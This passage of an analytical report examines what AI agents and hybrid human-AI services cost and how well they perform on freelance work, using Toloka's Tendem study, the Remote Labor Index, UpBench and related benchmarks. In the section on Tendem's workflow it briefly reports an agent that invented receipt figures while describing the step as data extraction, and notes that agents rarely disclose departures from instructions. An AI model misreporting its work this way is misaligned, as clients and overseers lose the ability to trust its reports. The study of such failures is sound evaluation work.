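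Newer models also raise the estimate. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9 percent and the same review and model run times, the formula gives 2.3. At that rate, the expert spends more time reviewing the work than repairing it, so faster review would help more than a further rise in quality.

However, review may not catch every mistake. Lijo imagines two analysts who ask a model for a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks much faster but has passed two errors on to someone else.

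Lijo proposes reporting how much time each additional error would have to add to cancel out the time AI saves. In an earlier experiment, consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it answered a business problem in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI. But they were right only 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so the break-even point is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes per error. AI would save time overall only if finding and undoing a wrong answer took less than that. The experimenters chose this problem because GPT-4 handled it badly, so the result does not apply to consulting in general.

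People who trust a model too much will probably check its work less, which shortens *R* and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, using drafts of which 30 percent contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3 percent, it made about seven fewer of the nine possible checks and missed the error in 22.5 percent of the briefs. The experiment did not include human reviewers, so the result may not apply to them.

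### Repairing the agent's work on Toloka's tasks

The same formula can estimate how long a client would wait after trying ChatGPT Agent first and hiring a freelancer whenever the result isn't Good. It requires averages, since medians cannot be combined this way. The agent takes 0.2 hours, 59.6 percent of its results fall short, and a freelancer takes 52.7 hours:

0.2 + 0.596 × 52.7 = 31.6 hours, plus the time for review.

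Going straight to a freelancer takes 52.7 hours, so trying the agent first cuts turnaround time by about 40 percent. Comparing only the agent's raw speed with the freelancer's suggests a saving of over 99 percent.

Dividing the formula by *H* shows why the saving is so close to the agent's Good rate of 40.4 percent. The share of time saved is

*w* − (*M* + *R*)/*H*.

On Toloka's tasks, the agent's acceptance rate is 40.4 percent and its running time is 0.4 percent of the freelancer's turnaround time, so the client saves about 40 percent of that time. GPT-5 has a similar acceptance rate on GDPval, at 39 percent, but running it and reviewing its output takes 28 percent of the expert's time, so the saving is 11 percent.

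Part of this difference arises because Toloka reports turnaround times, while GDPval reports hands-on times. A 15-minute check hardly matters to a client who would otherwise wait two days. But if one of Toloka's jobs takes about an hour of actual work, the same check uses up a quarter of that hour, and the saving in labour drops from 40 to about 15 percent. Trying the agent first can therefore shorten the wait considerably without saving much work. It also shifts some of the work to the client, who has to check the agent's output.

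The 31.6 hours depend on several further assumptions:

- **The client recognises a bad result.** Toloka's raters had passed an exam and knew the criteria. A client who misses invented contacts will finish sooner with a worse list.
- **Mediocre results need a new freelancer.** If the client edits them instead and hires someone only for Bad or refused tasks, the wait falls to 21.5 hours plus editing and review, a saving of up to 59 percent.
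- **The agent fails on tasks of average length.** If the tasks it fails take freelancers 20 percent longer than average, the wait rises to about 38 hours and the saving falls to 28 percent.

This calculation doesn't account for freelancers' failures. Only 53.2 percent of their results were Good, so many clients would still lack a usable result after 31.6 or 52.7 hours. If the agent's and the freelancer's successes are independent, trying the agent first gives the client a Good result on 40.4 + 0.596 × 53.2 = 72 percent of tasks. The real figure is probably lower because both tend to fail on hard tasks, but it can't be below the freelancers' 53.2 percent as long as the client recognises good work.

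A client could also keep hiring new freelancers until one delivers a Good result. With a 53.2 percent chance each time, this takes an average of 1.88 freelancers and 99 hours, or 59 hours if the client tries the agent first. Allowing for freelancers' failures therefore makes both routes slower, but trying the agent first still cuts the average time by about 40 percent.

### Do longer jobs defeat agents?

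Researchers also use hands-on hours to measure difficulty, assuming that jobs that take people longer are harder for an AI. The Remote Labor Index can test this assumption because Mazeika and colleagues asked the professionals how long each project had taken, and got answers for 84 percent of the projects. When a professional gave a range, they used the midpoint.

The median project took 11.5 hours, but the mean is 28.9 because a few very long projects, up to 450 hours, raise it. The median is a better guide to the typical project. The times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. With this median and mean, about two-thirds of projects would take between 3 and 45 hours. Comparing medians also makes the gap to GDPval look smaller, since the median for GDPval's public tasks is 5 hours.

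Mazeika and colleagues found a similar average among 275 completed jobs by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. That comparison may overrepresent hourly contracts, under which freelancers log their time. The hours in the index itself come from memory, often long after the project ended, and many are round numbers. People can misjudge their own working time. Lijo points out that the developers in METR's study were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. Such errors would make any link between a project's length and an agent's success harder to detect.

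In its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human completion time and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It attributes this to the variety of the work. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond current agents, while a piece of digital art or a program may take a person hours and a model minutes.

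The samples are still small. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, some of which have no recorded time. If the roughly 200 projects with recorded times are split into four equal groups, each group's success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a moderate decline in success rate as projects get longer could go unnoticed.

Other tests do show performance declining as tasks get longer. On GDPval, models win most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fall steadily after that. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76.3 percent of the tasks that took a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, compared with 44.4 percent of those that took less than 30 minutes. Short tasks can still be hard for agents because they require reading the screen closely and interacting with it precisely.

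The assumption matters most for METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that this isn't how long the model can work unattended. A model with an eight-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours.

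METR's tasks are mostly software work, where length and difficulty are more closely related, but the relationship is still uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

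The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons for the Remote Labor Index because the method fits the benchmark's results poorly. The time a job takes a professional is likewise a poor guide for a freelance client choosing which jobs to give an agent. The contact list and the engagement ring might each take a professional two hours, but the list needs web searches and a spreadsheet, while the ring needs someone who can see that the prongs look wrong.

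## What the finished work costs

Tendem is cheaper than the freelancers on the median task ($32.0 against $50.0) but more expensive on average ($69.2 against $48.0).

### A lower median and a higher average

Five invented jobs with roughly the same medians and averages show how a few expensive jobs can reverse the ranking.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
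| Hybrid | $20 | $25 | $32 | $40 | $230 | $32 | $69 |
| Freelancer | $35 | $45 | $50 | $52 | $58 | $50 | $48 |

The hybrid saves $65 over the first four jobs and then costs $172 more on the fifth. The real prices in the *Tendem* study are similarly uneven. The 94 tasks cost about $6,500 in total. Half of them cost $32 or less each, which adds up to about $1,500 at most, so the other half must account for at least 77 percent of the spending.

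The study gives a standard deviation of $9.3 for Tendem's average price, but this is probably the standard error. A standard deviation can't be smaller than the gap between the average and the median, which is $37 here. If $9.3 is the standard error, individual prices have a standard deviation of about $90, compared with $32 for the freelancers. Assuming the two sets of prices are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Tendem's extra cost runs from $2 to $41 per task.

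Freelancers' prices probably vary less than Tendem's because Toloka accepted a bid before the work began. A freelancer who bids $50 and finds the job harder than expected usually works the extra hours without more pay, whereas Tendem's cost rises with every hour an expert adds.

A client with one job will probably pay less with the hybrid, but the job could be one of the expensive ones, so a firm quote is more useful to that client than the median or the average. At the average prices, 100 jobs like Toloka's would cost about $6,900 with the hybrid and $4,800 with freelancers. Toloka's statement that Tendem reduces operational cost compared with freelancers is therefore true of the median task but not of the whole set, which cost 44 percent more with Tendem.

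The figure for Tendem is also only Toloka's own cost, while the figure for freelancers is what the client pays. If Toloka charged customers 25 percent above cost, Tendem's average would rise to about $87. A 56 percent markup would raise its median to $50, the same as the freelancers'. If Toloka's figures leave out Upwork's client fee, adding it at 5 percent would raise the freelancers' average by only $2.40.

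### The cost of a Good result

A cheap result that the client can't use is no bargain. Dividing the average price by the Good rate gives the average spending for each result that is ready for the client:

- **Tendem:** $69.2 / 0.745 = $93
- **Freelancers:** $48.0 / 0.532 = $90

The $3 difference is far smaller than its standard error of roughly $17, so the two cost about the same by this measure. Medians don't work for this calculation because a median multiplied by the number of tasks doesn't give the total spending. Dividing them would give $43 and $94, wrongly making Tendem look much cheaper.

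Cost per Good result is calculated as if all other results were worthless. If the client can also use the Mediocre results after some editing, Tendem produced 85 usable results at $77 each and the freelancers produced 74 at $61 each, not including the editing.

Tendem cost about $2,000 more than the freelancers over the 94 tasks and delivered 20 more Good results, or about $100 per additional Good result. That is worth paying only if a flawed result would cost the client more than $100.

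### Three ways to count savings

The Remote Labor Index gives prices only for the human work, as reported by the professionals who did it. Mazeika and colleagues give a median of $200 per project and a mean of $633, although dividing the total of $143,991 by 240 projects gives $600. Some projects cost over $10,000. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so they probably understate what the same work would cost now.

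"Dollars earned" is the total price of the human work for the projects that an agent completes. Nobody pays the agent, and the measure does not subtract what it costs to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects in the original study, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus had the highest total, $1,720 for six projects, an average of $287 each.

"Autoflation" treats the projects like the basket of goods in a price index. It measures how much cheaper the whole set becomes when a buyer can use AI for the projects that AI can complete:

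autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of human costs).

The cheapest acceptable cost is the professional's price or the cost of the cheapest successful AI deliverable, whichever is lower. The formula assigns an infinite cost to a failed AI deliverable, so it never replaces the professional's price. Autoflation pools the successes of every agent tested, so it can only stay level or rise as developers release new models. In the original study, the earnings of all the agent set-ups add up to $6,626, so autoflation was at most 4.6 percent, and lower if several agents completed the same projects.

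Scale Labs defines "cost savings" on its leaderboard page as the percentage saved on each project, averaged across all projects, with failures counted as zero.

Suppose a set contains three projects priced at $200, $600 and $5,000, and an agent completes only the $200 one, for $5. The lowest cost of getting acceptable work on all three is then $5 + $600 + $5,000 = $5,605, compared with $5,800 for human work alone, so autoflation is 3.4 percent. The saving is 97.5 percent on the first project and zero on the other two, an average of 32.5 percent. The table also shows what happens if the agent completes only the $5,000 project, for $50.

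| Measure | Completes only the $200 project | Completes only the $5,000 project | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 33% | 33% | What share of projects can the agent complete? |
| Dollars earned | $200 | $5,000 | How much paid human work could it replace? |
| Autoflation | 3.4% | 85.3% | How much less would the whole set cost? |
| Average saving per project | 32.5% | 33.0% | What percentage would a client save on a typical project? |

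The average saving nearly equals the automation rate when the agent costs little to run, but falls further below it as the agent's costs approach the freelancer's price. An agent that spends $150 on a $200 project saves only 25 percent.

Autoflation depends heavily on the largest projects. Wrongly passing a single $10,000 project could raise the index's autoflation by about 7 percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason for auditing every deliverable that passed.

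Neither savings measure includes the cost of failed attempts, so both are accurate only if the buyer knows in advance which projects the agent can complete. The omission hardly matters when an attempt costs $5. If an attempt costs $150, a buyer who tries the agent on all three projects and succeeds only on the first spends $450 on the agent and $5,600 on freelancers. The total of $6,050 is 4 percent more than hiring freelancers for everything, yet autoflation would show a saving of 0.9 percent.

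### What agents spend

In the 2025 runs, an AI deliverable for the Remote Labor Index cost an average of $2.34 to generate. Wang and colleagues found similar costs on their simpler tasks, $0.94 and $2.39 for two agents compared with $24.79 for a person. At $2.34 each, attempts at all 240 projects cost about $560. Manus completed six projects, so this comes to $94 per success, still well below the $287 average price of those projects.

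The 2026 runs may have cost much more, since the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and up to $150 for Fable 5. The center has not published the average spending. If Fable 5 had used its full budget on all 240 attempts, they would have cost $36,000, a quarter of the value of all the projects. With 38 successes, each completed project would have cost $947, more than the mean price of the human work. The actual cost is probably lower, since the center intended the limit to be enough for most projects.

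A higher success rate reduces the cost per completed project even if each attempt costs the same. Fable 5's 15.8 percent is no longer the best score on the index. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, along with about 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.2 also had a limit of $150 per attempt, the cost per completed project would be at most $363.

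The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an attempt, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5.1. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5 in tests by Artificial Analysis, despite a 75 percent cut in the price of cached input (text that a model has already processed and reads again).

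*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives costs from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real software project. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a task.

| Model and effort setting | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, High | $6.72 |
| Opus 5.5, Max | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, Max | $44.70 |

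Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but it cost nearly twice as much to reach almost the same score. Fable 5.2 scored lower at Max than at a cheaper setting. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a broader set of tests run by Artificial Analysis.

Coding tests can't show what a market report or a contact list would cost. Still, spending on this scale would matter for jobs like Toloka's, where a freelancer charges about $50, but hardly for a $5,000 project.

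### The client's own time

The price of a deliverable doesn't include the time the client spends writing the brief, checking the result and dealing with failures. Checks in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average. If the client's time is worth $30 an hour, a check of that length costs $5.70, more than twice the cost of producing the work with the 2025 agents.

Checking all 240 deliverables once would take about 46 hours and cost $1,368. Adding the $560 for generating them brings the total to about $1,930, more than the $1,720 of work that Manus could replace. A client who sent every project to Manus, the best agent of 2025, would therefore have lost money, although it completed six projects for a small fraction of the freelancers' price. A client can avoid some of this loss by giving the agent only the kinds of work it does well. But the raters could compare each deliverable with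 a professional's, so a client without one might need longer for each check.

The client's time also affects the comparison between Tendem and the freelancers. A client needs an average of 1.88 freelance orders to get one Good result, compared with 1.34 Tendem orders. If the client also spends $5 worth of time on each order, both options cost about $100 per Good result. If that time is worth more than $5, which is 10 minutes at $30 an hour, Tendem is cheaper. Posting a job on Upwork, reading the proposals and checking the result could easily take more than 10 minutes, but Toloka did not measure the client's time for either service.

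The previous section's review-and-repair calculation also applies to money. Suppose a client tries ChatGPT Agent first and pays a freelancer $48 whenever the result isn't Good. The agent avoids the freelancer's fee on 40.4 percent of tasks, which saves an average of $19.40 per task. The client comes out ahead only if running the agent and checking its work costs less than that. If the client's time is worth $30 an hour, $19.40 covers about 39 minutes per task, or less if freelancers charge more for the tasks the agent fails.

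ChatGPT Agent's cost per job depends on how many jobs the client gives it each month. If the subscription costs $200 a month, a client with 10 jobs a month pays $20 for each, which is more than the $19.40 saving. With 100 jobs, the cost drops to $2 each.

Newer agents' work needs less repair, but someone still has to check it for errors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees in a later round of its test.

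Some of the client's costs per job fall when the same kind of job comes up again. If a detailed brief for the agent takes half an hour to write, it costs $15, which is most of the saving on a single contact list. A client who orders a similar list every month can reuse the brief, and over ten lists its cost falls to $1.50 per list.

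## Systems that combine AI with human experts

The hybrid systems in these studies combine AI and people within a single job, whereas a client who tries an agent first and hires a freelancer for the failures uses them one after the other. Tendem's experts supervise the agent and can take over parts of its work. UpBench's experts only comment on the agent's draft. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, a person does one step and the agent does the rest.

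### How a job moves through Tendem

Toloka sets out the workflow in its *Tendem* study.

| Step | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | | The client describes the job and attaches files |
| Clarification | Reads the files and asks about unclear points | The client answers |
| Plan | Divides the job into steps and marks the critical or risky ones | An expert can audit the plan and check the marked steps |
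| Matching | Finds an expert with the right skills and estimates the time | |
| Execution | Works with a browser, office files, Python and a command line | The expert supervises, corrects drafts or takes over |
| Checks during the work | Tests its own and the expert's edits and updates the plan | The expert deals with problems the checks find |
| Final check | Compares the result with the client's requirements and files | A quality reviewer examines uncertain cases |
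| Delivery or rework | Delivers the result, or sends it back if serious faults remain | |

For the spreadsheet of mobile apps, the AI might ask whether a foreign company's US office counts as a headquarters. It might then mark the headquarters check as critical, because a mistake there would fill the list with contacts from the wrong companies.

The system calls an expert when sources conflict, when a check fails or when a step carries too much risk. The automated checks test whether the work follows the brief, units and totals agree, citations match their sources and the AI's answers are consistent. The expert can also step in whenever a draft needs improvement.

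Toloka describes the final check in two ways. In its list of steps, only uncertain cases go to a human reviewer, but elsewhere it says a reviewer traces how each deliverable was produced and compares it with the sources. Reviewing every deliverable would catch more errors, though it would also cost more.

Experts probably did a substantial part of the typical Tendem job. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, running an agent cost about $1 to $2.40 per task. If Tendem's AI costs a similar amount, most of its median price of $32 pays for people.

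This kind of escalation works only if the system detects that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely disclose when they depart from their instructions. One agent invented figures for five receipts but described the step as extracting data from them. Checking figures against their sources may catch this, but relying on the AI to express doubt will not.

*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows how much a system can lose by calling on people for the wrong items. On 1,886 test items about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, AI alone was right on 68.9 percent. People were right on a further 8.9 percent that the AI got wrong, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 77.8 percent. The actual combination scored 69.3 percent, partly because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which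 items needed a person. Freelance jobs offer more room for improvement. If the freelancer's success on a task is independent of ChatGPT Agent's, the freelancer would succeed where the agent fails on about 32 percent of all Toloka's tasks.

### Expert comments in UpBench

UpBench tests a lighter kind of help. Yi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the same simple scaffold, which let each model plan, act and review its work. The agents could save files and read text attachments, though images were among the most common attachments. They had no web access.

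If a job failed, the agent produced a new version using the job post, the rubric, its previous submission and an expert's comments on each criterion. The expert did not edit the work. The job counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed alone, out of 322 | 128 (39.8%) | 64 (19.9%) | 63 (19.6%) |
| Failed jobs tried again with feedback | 159 of 194 | 222 of 258 | 237 of 259 |
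| Of those, completed on the second try | 37 (23.3%) | 40 (18.0%) | 45 (19.0%) |
| Completed in total | 165 (51.2%) | 104 (32.3%) | 108 (33.5%) |

Expert feedback raised the share of jobs completed by 11 to 14 percentage points. Choosing a better model made a bigger difference, since Claude alone completed more jobs than either of the other two models did with an expert's help.

Some of the gain may come from having a second try. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no second attempts without feedback, so they cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of retrying. If attempts were independent, a retry without feedback would complete failed jobs at the agent's first-attempt success rate, which was 39.8 percent for Claude, 19.9 percent for Gemini and 19.6 percent for GPT-5. These rates are all higher than the share of failed jobs each agent completed with feedback. Real retries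 would do worse, because the failed jobs tend to be the harder ones. Still, feedback could account for anything from almost none of the gain to all of it.

Claude also made a third attempt at some jobs. From its results, Yi and colleagues estimated that an agent's completion rate would level off at 57 percent no matter how many attempts it made. They fitted a formula with three adjustable numbers to three data points, so the fit does not test the prediction.

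### Differences between kinds of work

The next table gives completion rates before and after one round of feedback.

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 19 | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
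| Writing | 43 | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Admin support | 33 | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

The job counts for software and admin support are calculated from the total and the percentages. When weighted by these counts, the first-attempt rates average 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than the published overall rates.

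Claude's rise from 64 to 93 percent in data science is a difference of only four jobs. The engineering results are better evidence because they cover 91 jobs. Expert feedback on those jobs raised Gemini by 23 percentage points and GPT-5 by 21, but Claude by only 4. With feedback, the two weaker agents finished at or just below the level Claude had reached alone, so the experts may have been pointing out faults that a better model avoids.

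The agents scored low in sales and admin support partly because they had no web access. Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index* includes a sample job that requires a list of every bank on a website, which the agents could not open. Another such job is the spreadsheet of mobile apps, which the agent failed both alone and with an expert's feedback, according to People Managing People. An expert can point out that a marketing director's email address is missing, but an agent without web access still cannot look it up.

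Even a list that passed might have been unusable for that client, because the rubric requires email addresses to be present and correctly formatted but does not require them to work.

Other rubrics contain requirements that are not in the job post. In one example, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to supply the topic later, but the rubric requires a particular title about the causes of obesity. The details may come from an attachment. If they don't, the agent can meet the requirement only by reading the rubric or the expert's comments. Feedback then helps by supplying missing information, much as a client would.

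### "Up to 70 percent" and the cost of feedback

Upwork says publicly that working with people raised agents' completion rates by "up to 70%". That figure matches the result for GPT-5, which completed 63 jobs before feedback and 108 after it, an increase of 71 percent. Claude completed more jobs than GPT-5 both before and after feedback, but its increase was 29 percent. GPT-5's percentage is higher partly because it started from a lower total. The same 45 extra jobs would have raised Claude's total by 35 percent.

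The index describes the results as the joint output of freelancers and agents, but the freelancers only wrote comments. The results therefore provide no evidence about a freelancer who uses an agent for part of a job and finishes the rest by hand.

Experts spent an average of 20 minutes on each round of feedback, according to VentureBeat, which interviewed Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's technology chief. Neither Upwork's index page nor its announcement, *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025), includes this figure. People Managing People reports 14.5 minutes for runs with human help and 3.6 minutes for runs without. The 14.5-minute figure probably measures how long the agent ran, since it is too short to include a 20-minute review.

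If the 20-minute figure is right, experts spent 53 hours on the 159 jobs that Claude attempted a second time. Of those jobs, 37 then passed, which works out to 86 minutes of expert time for each additional pass, compared with 105 minutes for GPT-5 and 111 for Gemini. At $30 an hour, each additional pass cost $43 to $56 in expert time, not counting the time spent checking jobs that passed the first time. Most of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so feedback would cost more than some of them were worth.

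Yi and colleagues propose a rule for this decision. Paying for extra help makes sense when the value of a finished job exceeds

(added cost) / (added probability of success).

This threshold is also $43 for feedback to Claude. They expect agents alone to be the best choice for the cheapest jobs, feedback for mid-value jobs and people for the most valuable ones. They base the boundaries on a simulation and warn that these will shift with the model, the task and the price of labour.

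Rabinovich told VentureBeat that a person working alone needs "orders of magnitude" more time than one working with an agent. UpBench cannot support this claim because nobody timed people doing the jobs without an agent. The original contracts lasted from nine hours to more than 100 days, but those figures measure elapsed time rather than time spent working.

The experts who gave feedback were among Upwork's highest-rated freelancers. As People Managing People points out, Upwork did not test less experienced reviewers, so a company that assigns reviews to whoever is free may see a smaller gain.

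### Giving one step to a person

Wang and colleagues tried dividing work between a person and an AI agent. In a data-analysis task, the agent Manus failed because it could not navigate the folders to find the right files. On a second run, a person gathered the files, and Manus produced a correct spreadsheet. It completed the analysis 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

This shows that a small amount of human work can complete a job the agent failed, but not how often it will. The researchers picked tasks that the agent had already failed, so they knew where it needed help. A client would have to pay for a failed first run to find that out, or guess in advance. If the 68.7 percent covers only the analysis, as the wording suggests, the time spent gathering files also reduces the saving.

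Wang and colleagues suggest dividing work according to how easily a program can do it. Agents would take steps such as cleaning a spreadsheet or coding a web page, while people would take steps that depend on seeing, such as reading a poor scan. The researchers leave open how to handle work in between, such as logo design, which software can do but people usually do by eye.

They also gave agents a written record of how people had done the same task. With this record, an agent that had earlier invented figures for scanned bills opened each one in turn and copied the numbers correctly. The record did not help with the missing files, probably because the agent already knew the steps but could not carry them out.

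Advice can therefore help an agent that has chosen a poor method, but someone has to take over a step that the agent cannot perform. Tendem's experts can advise and take over steps, while UpBench's could only advise, which may be one reason for Tendem's better results.

### What could explain Tendem's lead

Tendem's Good rate was 74.5 percent, compared with 53.2 percent for the freelancers, but AI use was not the only difference between them. Tendem has vetted experts and a separate check that can send their work back. The freelancers were the lowest acceptable bidders, had no reviewer and may also have used AI.

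Tendem's 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent combines the effect of human help with the difference between the two agents. Toloka did not report results for Tendem's own agent working alone on the 94 tasks, so the two effects can't be separated. It ran that agent on public tests of web browsing, general assistance and difficult knowledge questions, where the agent came close to the best systems, but those scores don't show how many of the 94 tasks it would have finished. Toloka also partly credits Tendem's lead in completeness to the checks between steps, but it did not test a version without them.

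Review alone could account for much of Tendem's lead over the freelancers. Of the freelancers' 94 results, 44 were not rated Good. The freelancers would have matched Tendem if a reviewer had sent these back and they had fixed 20 (45 percent). At UpBench's rescue rates of 18 to 23 percent, they would have fixed 8 to 10 and closed 40 to 50 percent of the gap. Freelancers might respond to comments better than UpBench's agents did, especially since 24 of the 44 results needed only some edits.

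If freelancers with more experience delivered Good results 65 percent of the time, a reviewer would need to fix only 27 percent of the rest to reach Tendem's rate. The published results are consistent with either a large or a small contribution from AI.

Several further comparisons would help separate the explanations.

| Missing comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Tendem's agent alone on the 94 tasks | what the experts and reviewers add |
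| The same experts with and without AI | what AI adds to an expert's work |
| A freelancer with a reviewer and one round of changes | what checking adds |
| Freelancers who pass Tendem's tests, working without review | what better selection adds |
| A freelancer told to use AI | whether an ordinary freelancer with AI can match the service |

Researchers can't fairly compare an expert's work with and without AI by having them repeat the same task, because the expert already knows the answer the second time. They can instead give each expert several tasks and randomly choose which ones allow AI.

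A fuller experiment would test all eight combinations of AI, expert selection and review, with each switched on or off. Toloka has tested roughly two of them. Running the other six on all 94 tasks would cost about $27,000 to $39,000 at the average prices of its freelancers and of Tendem. With 752 results, the average effect of each component would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to show whether one component accounts for most of the 21-point lead.

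### Experts with and without AI

*Joules-to-GDP* comes closest to making one of the missing comparisons. It uses GDPval's 220 public tasks to compare an AI model's work with the work of experts with and without AI. The model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the work of experts with AI only about half as often as it did the work of experts without it, which suggests that AI improved the experts' work.

One group of experts used AI and another worked without it, so the AI users may simply have been better at the job. An AI grader compared the two groups' work, and it may favour work that another AI helped to write. The grader agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases.

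A randomised trial avoids comparing different kinds of people. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave three standard design tasks to 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Participants worked with or without Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into prototypes. Among those who finished, people with access to the tool took about 20 percent less time, and product managers gained more than designers.

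All the researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. Looking only at people who finished also weakens the randomisation. If the tool helped slow participants finish tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, their times would raise the AI group's average and hide some of the benefit. If it led people to give up on hard tasks, the time saved would look too large.

Product managers, who were not professional designers, saved the most time in this trial. This matters for hybrid services such as those from Toloka and Upwork, which pair AI with proven experts. The time savings don't show whether the product managers' designs were as good.

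### Judging people and AI together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should run more "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI on tasks they solve together. They argue that testing AI alone encourages developers to build systems that replace people. Centaur evaluations can also measure qualities that matter only when someone uses the system, such as whether its explanations help a person check the result.

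In a centaur evaluation, researchers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how the result is scored. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, expresses performance as

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the amount of computing, *L* is the minutes of human time and *f* depends on the model. Researchers should report the result for the person alone, *f*(0, *L*), for the AI alone, *f*(*K*, 0), and for both together, *f*(*K*, *L*). They should also report how much each extra minute of human time improves performance.

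UpBench's results allow a rough estimate of that last figure. Across all 322 jobs, Claude received an average of about 10 minutes of feedback per job and its completion rate rose by 11.5 points, or a little over one point per minute. GPT-5 received about 15 minutes and gained 14 points, slightly less than one point per minute. These figures again include any benefit from trying twice, and UpBench has no result for a person working alone.

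Toloka reports all three results, but its freelancers were not Tendem's experts, and it tested ChatGPT Agent rather than Tendem's own agent. The formula requires the same people and the same model throughout, so these results cannot show how much the experts and the agent each contributed.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and cites evidence that results depend on how people and AI divide the work. In an experiment on creative work by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the draft, experts did worse because they stayed too close to its text. In both Tendem and UpBench, the AI produces the draft, so they may miss gains freelancers could get from using AI as a critic.

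The main objection to testing with people is that recruiting and timing them for every new model takes much longer than running an automated test. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose testing AI alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when a system is close to release. They accept that tests of AI alone are useful for answering a different question. Clients still need such tests to find out whether an agent can do a job without a freelancer.

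The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing people is hard to test, since nobody can observe what they would have built under other benchmarks. There is better evidence that how well a model works alone is a poor guide to how much it helps. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that then did them. On five of the seven, the model that did the task best did not give the best advice. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any model, and only one model's advice helped on average.

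In that test, an AI did the work and a panel of AI graders judged the results. A freelancer might ignore bad advice that a weaker model follows, or might trust it for the same reasons the model does. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably don't reproduce human biases and fatigue.

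## Which kinds of work the task collections leave out

The success rates, times and prices in these studies apply only to the kinds of work in their task collections. Toloka's set contains no contracts to review, and the Remote Labor Index has no category for writing. The researchers excluded some kinds of work on purpose and ended up with no examples of others.

### What each collection omits

| Collection | What it contains | Main omissions | Reason |
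|---|---|---|---|
| Tendem | 94 tasks in sales, operations, marketing and analysis | senior programming, medical and legal advice | Toloka avoided regulated fields and chose common types of job |
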